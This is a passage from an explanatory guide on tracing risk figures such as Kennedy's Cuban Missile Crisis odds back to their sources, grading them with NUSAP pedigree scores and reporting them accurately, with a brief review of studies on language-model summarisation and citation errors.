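- Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the researchers had, even when told to be accurate, and three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people.
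- Mike Thelwall and colleagues, in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, asked a small OpenAI model to assess 217 articles that were retracted or had other serious problems, thirty times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.
- Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues, in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, checked medical answers against the sources the models gave. Even for a model that could search the web, the sources failed to support about 30% of individual statements.

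The models in these studies are well behind those people use now, so the percentages are probably out of date. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to generalise more than older ones, so the problem may not have gone away by itself. A model that searches the web can also find an errata page in seconds, while most human readers won't look for one.

None of the three studies tested risk estimates, but the same errors could affect them. A model that generalises too broadly might turn "half of 162 respondents gave at least 10%" into "AI researchers expect a 10% chance of extinction", and one that fails to account for retractions might omit an author's note from a year later. The asteroid odds of 1 in 20,000 have had three decades to spread through books and websites, so they could outnumber the later figures in a model's training data. These are guesses based on how models behave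 elsewhere. The best-documented case involving a forecast is the automatic summary of the LEAP announcement, which kept the old wording.

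## How to trace a figure to its origin

Anyone who finds a risk figure in an article or a chatbot's answer can try to trace it to its origin. This mostly involves opening documents and comparing sentences.

1. Copy the claim word for word, along with its date and any reference. A paraphrase in your notes is already one more restatement.
2. Open the source it cites and find the passage. If the passage isn't there, write that down.
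3. Record the seven facts from that passage (outcome, horizon, condition, whose judgement, statistic, method and date). Leave a blank where the source is silent.
4. Put the two wordings side by side and note every change, including small ones such as a lost "at least".
5. Follow that source's own citation and repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. Search separately for earlier uses, because citations lead only to what an author chose to cite. Try the most unusual words in the claim, and try the number in other forms. Someone looking for 0.1% a year should also search for 1 in 1,000 and for 9.5% a century.
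7. Check errata pages, other editions and archived copies of web pages.
8. Stop at the document that produced the number, or record where the trail ends.

Step 2 matters even when a footnote looks respectable, because footnotes can be wrong. In the 2024 reprint of their review, Beard and colleagues compare two conflicting estimates of the risk from influenza laboratories. The note for the first estimate, by Lipsitch and Inglesby, cites a different paper, by Inglesby and Relman, about the deliberate use of biological agents. The correct paper is cited in a note a few lines earlier. The reprint may have introduced the mistake, so step 7 would mean checking the 2020 journal version.

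A document is probably the origin of a figure if it explains how somebody arrived at it, or if a person gives it there as their own opinion. If the document only cites someone else for the figure, the origin is at least one step further back.

### Kennedy's odds of war

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two countries were close to war. President John F. Kennedy's estimate of the danger has been repeated ever since. In a recent version, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2022), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote that Kennedy, "in a quiet aside with his brother" in the middle of the crisis, put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

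The sentence gives no source, so the next step is to search for its wording. A search for "one in three and even" turns up many other versions, which give the same numbers but differ in almost everything else.

The sources differ first on whom Kennedy told. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Nuclear War* (2022), he told his cabinet, and the odds were for "an all-out nuclear war". A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) wrote that Kennedy assessed the odds of nuclear war that way "at one stage", but mentioned no audience.

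Other sources give the outcome simply as war. *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler 2016) first gives the chance of "war with the Soviet Union", then in the next sentence calls it a high risk of "a nuclear exchange". The Harvard Gazette (2007) also changes who made the estimate, reporting that "historians" put the odds of war between one in three and even. The same article quotes Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, who put the figure into print.

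Allison's own accounts have changed over the years. In a radio interview broadcast by Connecticut Public (2012), he said that Kennedy had estimated the chances of war "after the fact". The transcript gives the estimate as "between one and three and even", a slip for "one in three" that would help to identify anyone who copied from it. In the abstract of *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a magazine article from the same year, Allison wrote that Kennedy put the chance of "escalation to war" in that range during the standoff. In October 2022 he told the interviewer Powell that Kennedy had believed the risk of nuclear war to be "greater than one in three". This drops the upper end of the range, although the interview was shortened and the cut may not have been Allison's.

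*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) gives most of the information needed to trace the figure. Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer who has written about nuclear risk for years, credits it to Sorensen, who reported that Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". A footnote cites page 705 of Sorensen's 1965 book *Kennedy*.

Sorensen's sentence is about the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war. Kennedy "later said" the odds had seemed that way to him at the time. Graves keeps both details in *Time to nuclear Armageddon*, while most other versions omit them. In a separate book chapter, Hellman keeps the second, writing that Kennedy gave the odds "later".

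Allison's two accounts from 2012 are compatible because Kennedy was describing afterwards a belief he had held during the crisis. If "later" means after the crisis ended on 28 October 1962, he said it within about thirteen months, before his assassination on 22 November 1963.

| Step | Document | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the claim | Allison, 2022 | Risk of nuclear war; said to his brother during the crisis; no source named |
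| Search for the wording | Ten other versions | Disagreement over the event, the timing, the audience and the estimator |
| Find a version with a reference | Hellman, 2022 | Odds of war; cites page 705 of Sorensen's book |
| Go to the book | Sorensen, 1965 | Odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war; Kennedy said so later |
| Look behind the book | Kennedy's remark, 1962 or 1963 | A spoken remark with Sorensen as the witness; the trail ends |

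The mentions of Kennedy's brother and the cabinet are still unexplained. Kennedy may have said the same thing twice, and Allison may know of a second record. That record could be in the tapes Kennedy secretly made of many of his meetings, or in his brother Robert's memoir of the crisis. Unless somebody finds such a record, Sorensen's account is better supported, and Allison's radio remark agrees with it.

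Differences in wording also suggest how the figure spread. Hellman's quotation has "one out of three", but Allison's abstract, Stigler, the Bulletin and Homeland Security Newswire all quote it with "in" instead of "out of" (Allison's abstract uses digits). Some of them probably copied the phrase from one another or from an earlier writer without opening the book, though the slip is easy enough that all four could have made it independently. In a text that Vandenbroeck posted around 2025, the wording has changed again, to "between one in three and one in two", so a search for "even" would miss it.

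### Does it matter that he said "war"?

A writer who changes Kennedy's "war" to "nuclear war" is adding a judgement about how the war would have gone and crediting it to Kennedy. Kennedy may well have meant nuclear war, since a war between the superpowers in 1962 would arguably have been one. But he didn't have some of the information that now makes escalation to nuclear war look so likely. Allison writes in his abstract that there were about 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, which the local Soviet commander could have launched without further codes from Moscow. Hellman points out that the Americans who wanted to invade didn't know about these weapons.

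The distinction also affects comparisons with what Kennedy's advisers thought. Hellman compares the president's odds with a remark by Douglas Dillon, a member of his advisory committee, that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at 1 in 100. Kennedy and Dillon may differ partly because they were talking about different events, but that can hardly explain all of the gap between Kennedy and Bundy. If Bundy's figure was for a nuclear exchange, the two estimates would be consistent only if a war had a 2% or 3% chance of becoming nuclear, which seems far too low.

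Hellman doesn't rely on any of these figures, warning that the participants sometimes had reasons to play down or exaggerate the risk. After studying the crisis, he puts the chance that one like it would escalate to full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%. He also assumes that such a crisis happens about once every sixty years. At exactly 10%, that gives a yearly risk of roughly 0.17% from such crises alone. Someone who used Kennedy's odds as the chance of nuclear war in each crisis would get 0.56% to 0.83%, three to five times as much, without any new evidence about nuclear weapons.

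None of this shows whether Kennedy's estimate was right. It was not an estimate of human extinction, though it often appears in writing about existential risk.

### Recording the chain

A table of steps is enough for one figure. Someone who traces dozens, or wants others to be able to combine their records, needs consistent names for the links. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a vocabulary for this called PROV in 2013.

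PROV has three basic kinds of thing. An entity is anything with a history, such as a book, a single sentence or a spoken remark. An activity is something that happens to entities, such as an interview or a round of editing. An agent is a person or organisation responsible for an entity or activity. Links between entities run from the later one to the one it came from. The broadest link is derivation, which means only that somebody made one entity out of another. Quotation, revision and primary source are special kinds of derivation.

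| Later entity | Relation in PROV | Earlier entity |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman's sentence about Kennedy | wasQuotedFrom | Sorensen, page 705 |
| Hellman's report as updated on 15 November 2022 | wasRevisionOf | Hellman's report of 14 October 2022 |
| Stigler's "nuclear exchange" | wasDerivedFrom | Stigler's "war with the Soviet Union" |
| Allison's sentence of 2022 | wasDerivedFrom | Kennedy's remark, by an unknown route |
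| Sorensen, page 705 | wasQuotedFrom | Kennedy's remark |
| Hellman's sentence about Kennedy | hadPrimarySource (arguable) | Sorensen, page 705 |

The choice of relation shows how much the tracer knows. Hellman gives a page number, so "quotation" is safe. If Allison's sentence is accurate, it must go back to something Kennedy said, but nothing in it shows that Allison consulted Sorensen's book, so the weaker "derivation" is the better choice.

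The last row is arguable because W3C's PROV standard defines a primary source strictly. Somebody with direct experience of the subject must have produced it at the time, "without benefit from hindsight". Sorensen had direct experience because he advised Kennedy during the crisis, but his book came out three years later, when everyone knew that there had been no war. Many historians would still call a participant's book a primary source. A tape of Kennedy giving the odds in October 1962 would clearly meet PROV's definition.

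PROV has no standard relation for "changed the event from war to nuclear war", which is what a reader most wants to know, but it lets people add their own details to any link. Each link should at least record the old wording, the new wording, the date someone checked them, and whether the tracer saw the earlier document or relied on a later writer's description of it. A spreadsheet with those columns works as well as specialist software.

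### Auditing a whole literature

Tracing one claim can't show how common a mistake is. That requires tracing a sample of claims, in a project similar to Greenberg's map of citations about a muscle disease but not necessarily as large.

The auditor first decides which texts count, for example every English-language article since 2000 that gives Kennedy's odds, and lists as many as the searches can find. The auditor then draws a random sample from the list, because texts picked for being interesting would be disproportionately ones with errors. Sampling journal papers, news and blogs separately also helps, since they probably contain errors at different rates.

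The twelve texts about Kennedy's odds, including Hellman's report and Allison's 2022 article, show what coding involves. Six give the event as war, five give it as nuclear war, and Stigler gives both. The texts came from search engine results, so they don't show that half of all writers get the event right. They also aren't independent, since four report Allison's words and two are by Hellman. An auditor could limit this overlap by sampling one text per author.

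Two people should code each text without seeing each other's answers, using written rules with examples. They will agree on some texts by luck, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for that:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 100 restatements and decide whether each one changed the event. The first finds 40 changes and the second 38. They agree on 30 changes and on 52 texts without one, so they agree on 82% of the texts. If each had marked changes at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on 0.40 × 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.62, or about 52%. Kappa is then about 0.62, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is decent, but the coders still have to resolve 18 disagreements. They should publish the kappa from before they do so, because a kappa calculated afterwards would be 1.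 If they settle on 38 changes, the margin of error from sampling is about 10 percentage points either way.

Beard and colleagues listed the Stern Review's 0.1% among individual judgements of the overall probability of extinction, next to Martin Rees's odds, but Aird left it out of the database because it wasn't meant as an estimate. Both had thought about how to classify the figure, and a rule set in advance for treating modelling assumptions would have made the choice visible.

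The last step is to count distinct origins. Two texts share an origin if their chains end at the same document or statement, however different the texts look. Eleven of the twelve texts credit Kennedy. The Harvard Gazette credits "historians", but its range probably also comes from Kennedy, because it is identical to his and nobody names a historian.

A review's source numbers are not a reliable way to count separate studies, because one work may have several. In the review by Beard and colleagues, the 2008 Oxford conference survey has five source numbers, one for the overall risk and the rest for separate hazards, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper has two. This numbering suits a catalogue of claims, but it means that the 66 sources represent at most 61 separate studies. Counting each of those two works once would change the results only slightly, lowering the share of sources that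 rely on subjective opinion from 45% to a little over 40%.

### When the trail ends

Some citation chains stop before they reach a document that anyone can read. Beard and colleagues found two quite different examples.

The first is "The Fermi Paradox: Three Models", a 2006 working paper by Robert Pisani, who was in the statistics department at the University of California, Berkeley. The sources that cite it credit Pisani with quantifying existential risk through the Great Filter argument, which connects humanity's chance of dying out soon with the chance that there is intelligent life on other planets. Beard and colleagues knew of no other attempt to get a finished probability from that argument. (They left out one later paper because its answer depends on how many nearby civilisations have reached our level, which its authors didn't estimate.) Several citations therefore indicate that Pisani's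 result exists, but readers can't look at it.

A copy may still be available from Pisani, from someone who cited the paper, or on an archived version of the department's website. Asking each citing author whether they read the paper or took the reference from someone else would also help, since five citations from people who had read it would be much better evidence than five copies of one reference.

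The second case is a forecast of the probability of nuclear war. Beard and colleagues write that Open Philanthropy commissioned it from superforecasters. They add in a note that the data are not public and refer the reader to a forum comment by Carl Shulman. Shulman was replying to the 2018 post whose author wanted better support for the 10% or 19% chance of extinction.

Only the numbers are available here, without the document they came from. Shulman gave the forecasters' median as a 2% chance that a state would carry out a nuclear attack killing at least one person before 2021. Most people would take "nuclear war" to mean something much larger. If such an attack happened, the forecasters thought it 84% likely that fewer than ten weapons would explode, and only 3% likely that a hundred or more would. That puts the chance of the larger attack at 3% of 2%, or 0.06%. A writer who had only the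 review's description could easily mistake the 2% for the chance of a war that destroys civilisation.

The comment also contains an error. Its last two categories are 100 to 999 weapons and "100 or more", which overlap. Another reader asked whether the second should be 1,000 or more, and it surely should. But nobody outside the project can check the comment against the original table, or find out how many forecasters answered and how much their answers differed.

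Shulman is a good witness because he suggested the questions to Open Philanthropy himself, so it's reasonable to repeat the figure as his account of unpublished data. A report can accurately say that several sources cite an unpublished 2006 paper by Pisani, but the claim that Pisani estimated the risk of extinction relies on people who may never have seen the paper.

A failed search doesn't show that a figure is false or made up, but it is stronger evidence of a problem when the source should be easy to find. Working papers from 2006 often disappear when universities reorganise their websites. If a writer credits a figure to a large survey from last year and no trace of the survey can be found, a mistake or an invention is much more likely.

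An untraced figure shouldn't count as an extra estimate beside those whose origins are known, because it may be one of them in different words. Publishing the earliest use found, with its date and a list of the places and phrases searched, lets the next person continue from where the last one stopped. Finding even one old copy of Pisani's paper would be reason to resume the search.

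## How to grade a traced figure and report it

Grading a figure means judging how good the evidence and method behind it are, which is separate from tracing where it came from. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI can be traced in one step, because he gives it in *The Precipice* as his own judgement and explains how he reached it, but it is still one person's educated guess.

### A notation with five parts

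*The NUSAP Categories* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) describes a notation for the numbers that scientists give to policy makers. NUSAP stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, publishes guidance on using it.

The numeral is the number itself, written no more precisely than its author meant it. PBL points out that "a million" doesn't mean a number between 999,999 and 1,000,001. Likewise, "1 in 6" doesn't mean 16.67%. The unit is what the number measures, including a date if that matters. For a risk estimate, the unit includes the outcome, time horizon and condition.

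Spread is the margin of error, such as "a factor of 3". Assessment is a brief judgement of whether the number is likely to be too high or too low, such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic". PBL warns that people can estimate this kind of error well only in retrospect, which no one could do after human extinction.

Pedigree describes how people produced the number. Graders score it from 0 to 4 on several criteria. PBL's example, shortened here, was designed for data on emissions, but most of it also works for risk estimates:

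| Score | Proxy representation | Empirical basis | Methodological rigour | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exactly the quantity wanted | Controlled experiments, large samples | Best practice in an established discipline | Independent measurements of the same thing |
| 3 | A good fit | Historical or field data, small samples | Reliable method, or best practice in a young discipline | Independent measurements of something closely related |
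| 2 | Correlated, but a different thing | Modelled or indirect data | Acceptable method, limited agreement on its reliability | Measurements that aren't independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guesses, rules of thumb | Preliminary method of unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect checks |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | None |

### Scoring two figures

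titotal gives a figure from the physical record, a chance of about 1 in 14,000 that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next fifty years. (A caldera is the basin left when the ground collapses into an emptied magma chamber.) Yellowstone has had three such eruptions, roughly 2.1 million, 1.3 million and 640,000 years ago. The two gaps average 730,000 years, which gives 1 in 14,600 for fifty years, so the figure probably comes from a calculation like this.

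These are reasonable scores for the Yellowstone figure and for Ord's 1 in 10:

- Proxy representation: Yellowstone gets 3, because a long-run average is a good but imperfect guide to the next fifty years. Ord gets 4, because he was estimating exactly the quantity in question, the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI.
- Empirical basis: Yellowstone gets 3, because geologists have dated real eruptions, though only a few. Ord gets 1 for an educated guess.
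- Methodological rigour: Yellowstone gets 2. The dating methods are well established, but the calculation assumes a steady average rate, which two gaps can't confirm. Ord gets 1, because nobody knows how reliable this kind of reflection is.
- Validation: Yellowstone gets 1, because the worldwide record of very large eruptions is only an indirect check. Ord gets 0, because there is nothing to compare his figure with except other opinions.

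An estimate can have a narrower spread than another but a weaker pedigree. If eruptions happen at random at a steady average rate, two gaps between them give a 95% range of about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 120,000, whose ends differ by a factor of more than 20. Ord's range extends a factor of 3 in either direction, so its ends differ by a factor of only 9. His range is narrower because it is also a judgement, not because he had better evidence.

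The scores also depend on what someone uses the figure for. The Yellowstone figure is the probability of an eruption, which most of humanity might well survive. If a writer quotes it as a risk of extinction, its proxy score falls to 1 and its other scores stay the same.

### Why the scores shouldn't become one number

The Yellowstone figure scores 9 out of 16 and Ord's scores 6. If someone quotes the Yellowstone figure as an extinction risk, its score drops to 7, and the two figures look almost equally good. That is misleading because Ord's 4 for estimating the right thing offsets his lack of data in the total. The steps on the scale also aren't equal, so two low scores aren't equivalent to one high score with the same total.

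PBL does add up the scores for one purpose, dividing the total by the maximum possible to get the "strength" of each input to a model. It then plots strength against how much the input affects the result. The plot is useful because a weak input does little harm if the result hardly depends on it. But readers still need the separate scores to see what is wrong with a weak input.

*Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent* (Ciroth, Muller and Weidema, 2012) describes how ecoinvent, a database of the environmental effects of products, converts pedigree scores into standard deviations. The formula is valid only for data with a lognormal distribution, and the project aimed to give the conversion a better empirical basis. For extinction risks, there are no outcomes to base such a conversion on, so an error bar calculated from the scores would be another guess.

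There is little evidence on how well graders agree. PBL recommends a "kite diagram", in which the experts' lowest scores mark out a green area and their highest scores an amber one. A wide amber band shows disagreement that an average would hide. In some cases a single low score shrank the green area so much that a lighter green area was added to show the result without that score.

Nobody seems to have measured agreement on existential risk figures, and graders may well agree less on them. A grader who thinks a personal judgement can't measure anything could reasonably give Ord's figure 0 for proxy representation instead of 4. Two people should therefore score each figure separately and publish both sets of scores with their reasons.

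### Rating the methods instead

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods of estimating existential risk, not individual figures. They used four criteria:

- Rigour is how well the method uses the limited evidence.
- Uncertainty is how well it handles what nobody knows.
- Accessibility is how easily a small research group can apply it.
- Utility is how far the results help people to choose policies and explain them.

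These are their ratings for six of the methods:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
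| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very Low | High |

Extrapolation gets a lower rating for rigour than one person's opinion, but the Yellowstone figure, an extrapolation, has a better pedigree than Ord's. The ratings cover extrapolation as people use it for existential risk, where they often extend a pattern far beyond the data, whereas the Yellowstone figure is for the same kind of event as those in the record. A method's rating shows what to check in a figure, but the figure still needs its own grade. Accessibility matters when choosing a method but doesn't affect the quality of the resulting figure.

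Baum replied in 2020 that methods rated well on the other three criteria tended to be rated poorly for accessibility, so better estimates take more work. The table mostly supports this, except that weighting people's opinions by their past accuracy or reputation is harder than an ordinary survey and gets no better ratings.

In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off but argued that researchers could easily improve on both counts. Their original review gave some examples. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, yet few who publish personal estimates mention any training. Setting out one's reasoning also takes little effort. Beard, Rowe and Fox think people avoid it mainly to protect their reputations, since others might find a mistake.

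Baum also questioned whether every risk needs a number. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking regardless of the risk's size, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the probability it produces.

### Likelihood and confidence

Beard and colleagues praise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, for separating likelihood from confidence. Under the IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (2010), likelihood is the probability of a result. Authors rate their confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. A "likely" result has a probability above 66%. Canada in Changing Climate's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* uses the same scales but describes the boundaries as "fuzzy".

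The confidence scale would suit existential risk estimates well. For example, "about 1 in 10, with very low confidence" is a fair summary of Ord's AI estimate, as long as readers don't take low confidence to mean low probability.

The likelihood words are much less suitable because the lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and Ord's 1 in a million for asteroids would both fall into that category, although one is 3,800 times the other. It is better to give the probability as a number and the confidence in words, with a reason. Even IPCC author teams have combined the two scales in different ways, often without explaining how.

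### Keeping a published figure corrected

The IPCC also has a written procedure for handling errors, which anyone can start by reporting one. The protocol, adopted in 2011, covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time (IPCC, 2011). It excludes new knowledge and differences of opinion, and the IPCC (2024) repeats in a factsheet that later findings don't count as errors.

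If the authors agree that they made a mistake, they usually write the correction themselves. If they disagree, a small review group examines the text. If the two sides still disagree, a committee of at least three outside experts takes over. If the committee can't resolve the dispute, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum" to show that the question remains open. Before publishing any correction, the people in charge check whether it affects the summary for policymakers, which far more people read.

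A correction needs only a few details. The IPCC's *Error protocol* page has a list of corrections to the special report on 1.5°C of warming. One entry gives the page, section and line, and replaces "about 70%" with "78%". The list also gives the date it was last updated.

The protocol covers errors like Ord's missing zero, and a check for knock-on effects would have found the two comparisons that depended on it. It doesn't cover Carlsmith's change of mind from 5% to more than 10%, or the 1994 asteroid odds, which became outdated because astronomers found more asteroids. The IPCC leaves new knowledge for its next report, but many risk estimates never get a new edition. A list of changes to risk figures therefore needs to include outdated figures as well as mistakes, and to give the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason for each change.

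The full IPCC procedure would be too slow for most publishers of risk estimates, because a disputed error can go through four stages of up to two months each before the outside experts propose what to do. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, reworded its 23% figure within about three weeks. A small organisation can skip the committees and still keep a public list.

### What to write

The usual way to quote Ord leaves out or changes most of what a reader needs:

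> There is a 1 in 6 chance that humans will go extinct this century.

A better version takes two sentences:

> In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord judged the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years to be about 1 in 6, allowing for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent one. Existential catastrophes include human extinction and any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

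The rewrite contains all seven facts. "Judged" covers both the method and the statistic, since the number is one person's best guess. If there is room for only one short sentence, it needs at least who said it, when, the outcome and the horizon, which makes it hardly longer than the bad version: "In 2020 Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6."

Some rules cover most other cases:

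- Always give the date, and use the past tense. "Ord put the risk at 1 in 6" will still be true if he changes his mind. If he has already done so, give both figures.
- Give a range if the source has one, and say what it covers. Don't make a range out of two people's single guesses, because it would show only that they disagree.
- Choose a verb that fits the pedigree. Somebody calculated the Yellowstone figure from dated eruptions, while Ord judged and the Stern Review assumed.
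- Give no number if nobody can find out what it was an estimate of, or if the speaker declined to give one. Leave out an assumption or a tolerance limit too if there isn't room to explain what it is.

A writer can also leave out a number that the argument doesn't need. Someone who wants hospitals to keep more protective equipment can make the case without citing a probability of extinction.

### Should governments use these numbers?

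Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use these estimates to make policy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI well enough to provide that explanation.

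They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past events, but nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. For asteroids, scientists extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use nuclear test data to work out how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which others would have to trust because of the forecaster's record.

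Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record could ever be long enough. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

The figure of a hundred million forecasts depends heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters predict different events and only about one event in a hundred is rare enough for their answers to differ. If they forecast the same events, all with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about 1,100 forecasts would be enough. But the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had produced only 38 answers by mid-2025, and skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to extinction. The objection therefore holds, even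 though the test could need far fewer than a hundred million forecasts.

Defenders of rough numbers reply that governments have to decide anyway, and that it is better to base a decision on a stated guess than an unstated one. titotal traces this argument to a post by Scott Alexander and illustrates it with the population of Tanzania. Someone who doesn't know the figure still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so even a poor guess adds some information. titotal answers that an invented number will probably be a bad one, and that a probability of extinction has no such limits to keep the error small.

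Another of titotal's examples helps test the defenders' claim. An imaginary friend, Ed, knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to rule out an eruption, so he gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of erupting in the next fifty years. That is about 700 times too high. Because Ed gave a number, anyone can show him how far off he is, which they couldn't do if he had said only that an eruption was possible.

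That supports the defenders, but Ed's guess can be corrected only because there is a record of eruptions to compare it with. With AI, a critic can show that an estimate leaves out a step, counts something twice or contradicts the author's other views. Such checks are a real benefit of stating a number, but they don't establish what the right number is.

The critics also rely on an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions are likely to increase existential risk, a claim they leave to be defended in a later essay. A reader commented that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and that if policies should be helpful even when the risk is negligible, they should also be helpful when it is high. The reader has a point. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk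 because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom, a principle about government that provides no evidence about the risk.

Grading can settle part of this dispute. Both sides could accept that Ord's 1 in 10 scores badly for empirical basis and validation, and that nobody should present it as a measurement. The superforecasters' 0.38% came from a more careful process, so it might score a point or two higher for method, but it is no better validated, so neither figure can establish whether the risk is large or small.

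Grading can't settle how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Two people could agree on every score in the table and still want opposite policies, because one thinks restrictions on AI need strong proof and the other thinks a poorly understood chance of extinction is reason enough for caution.
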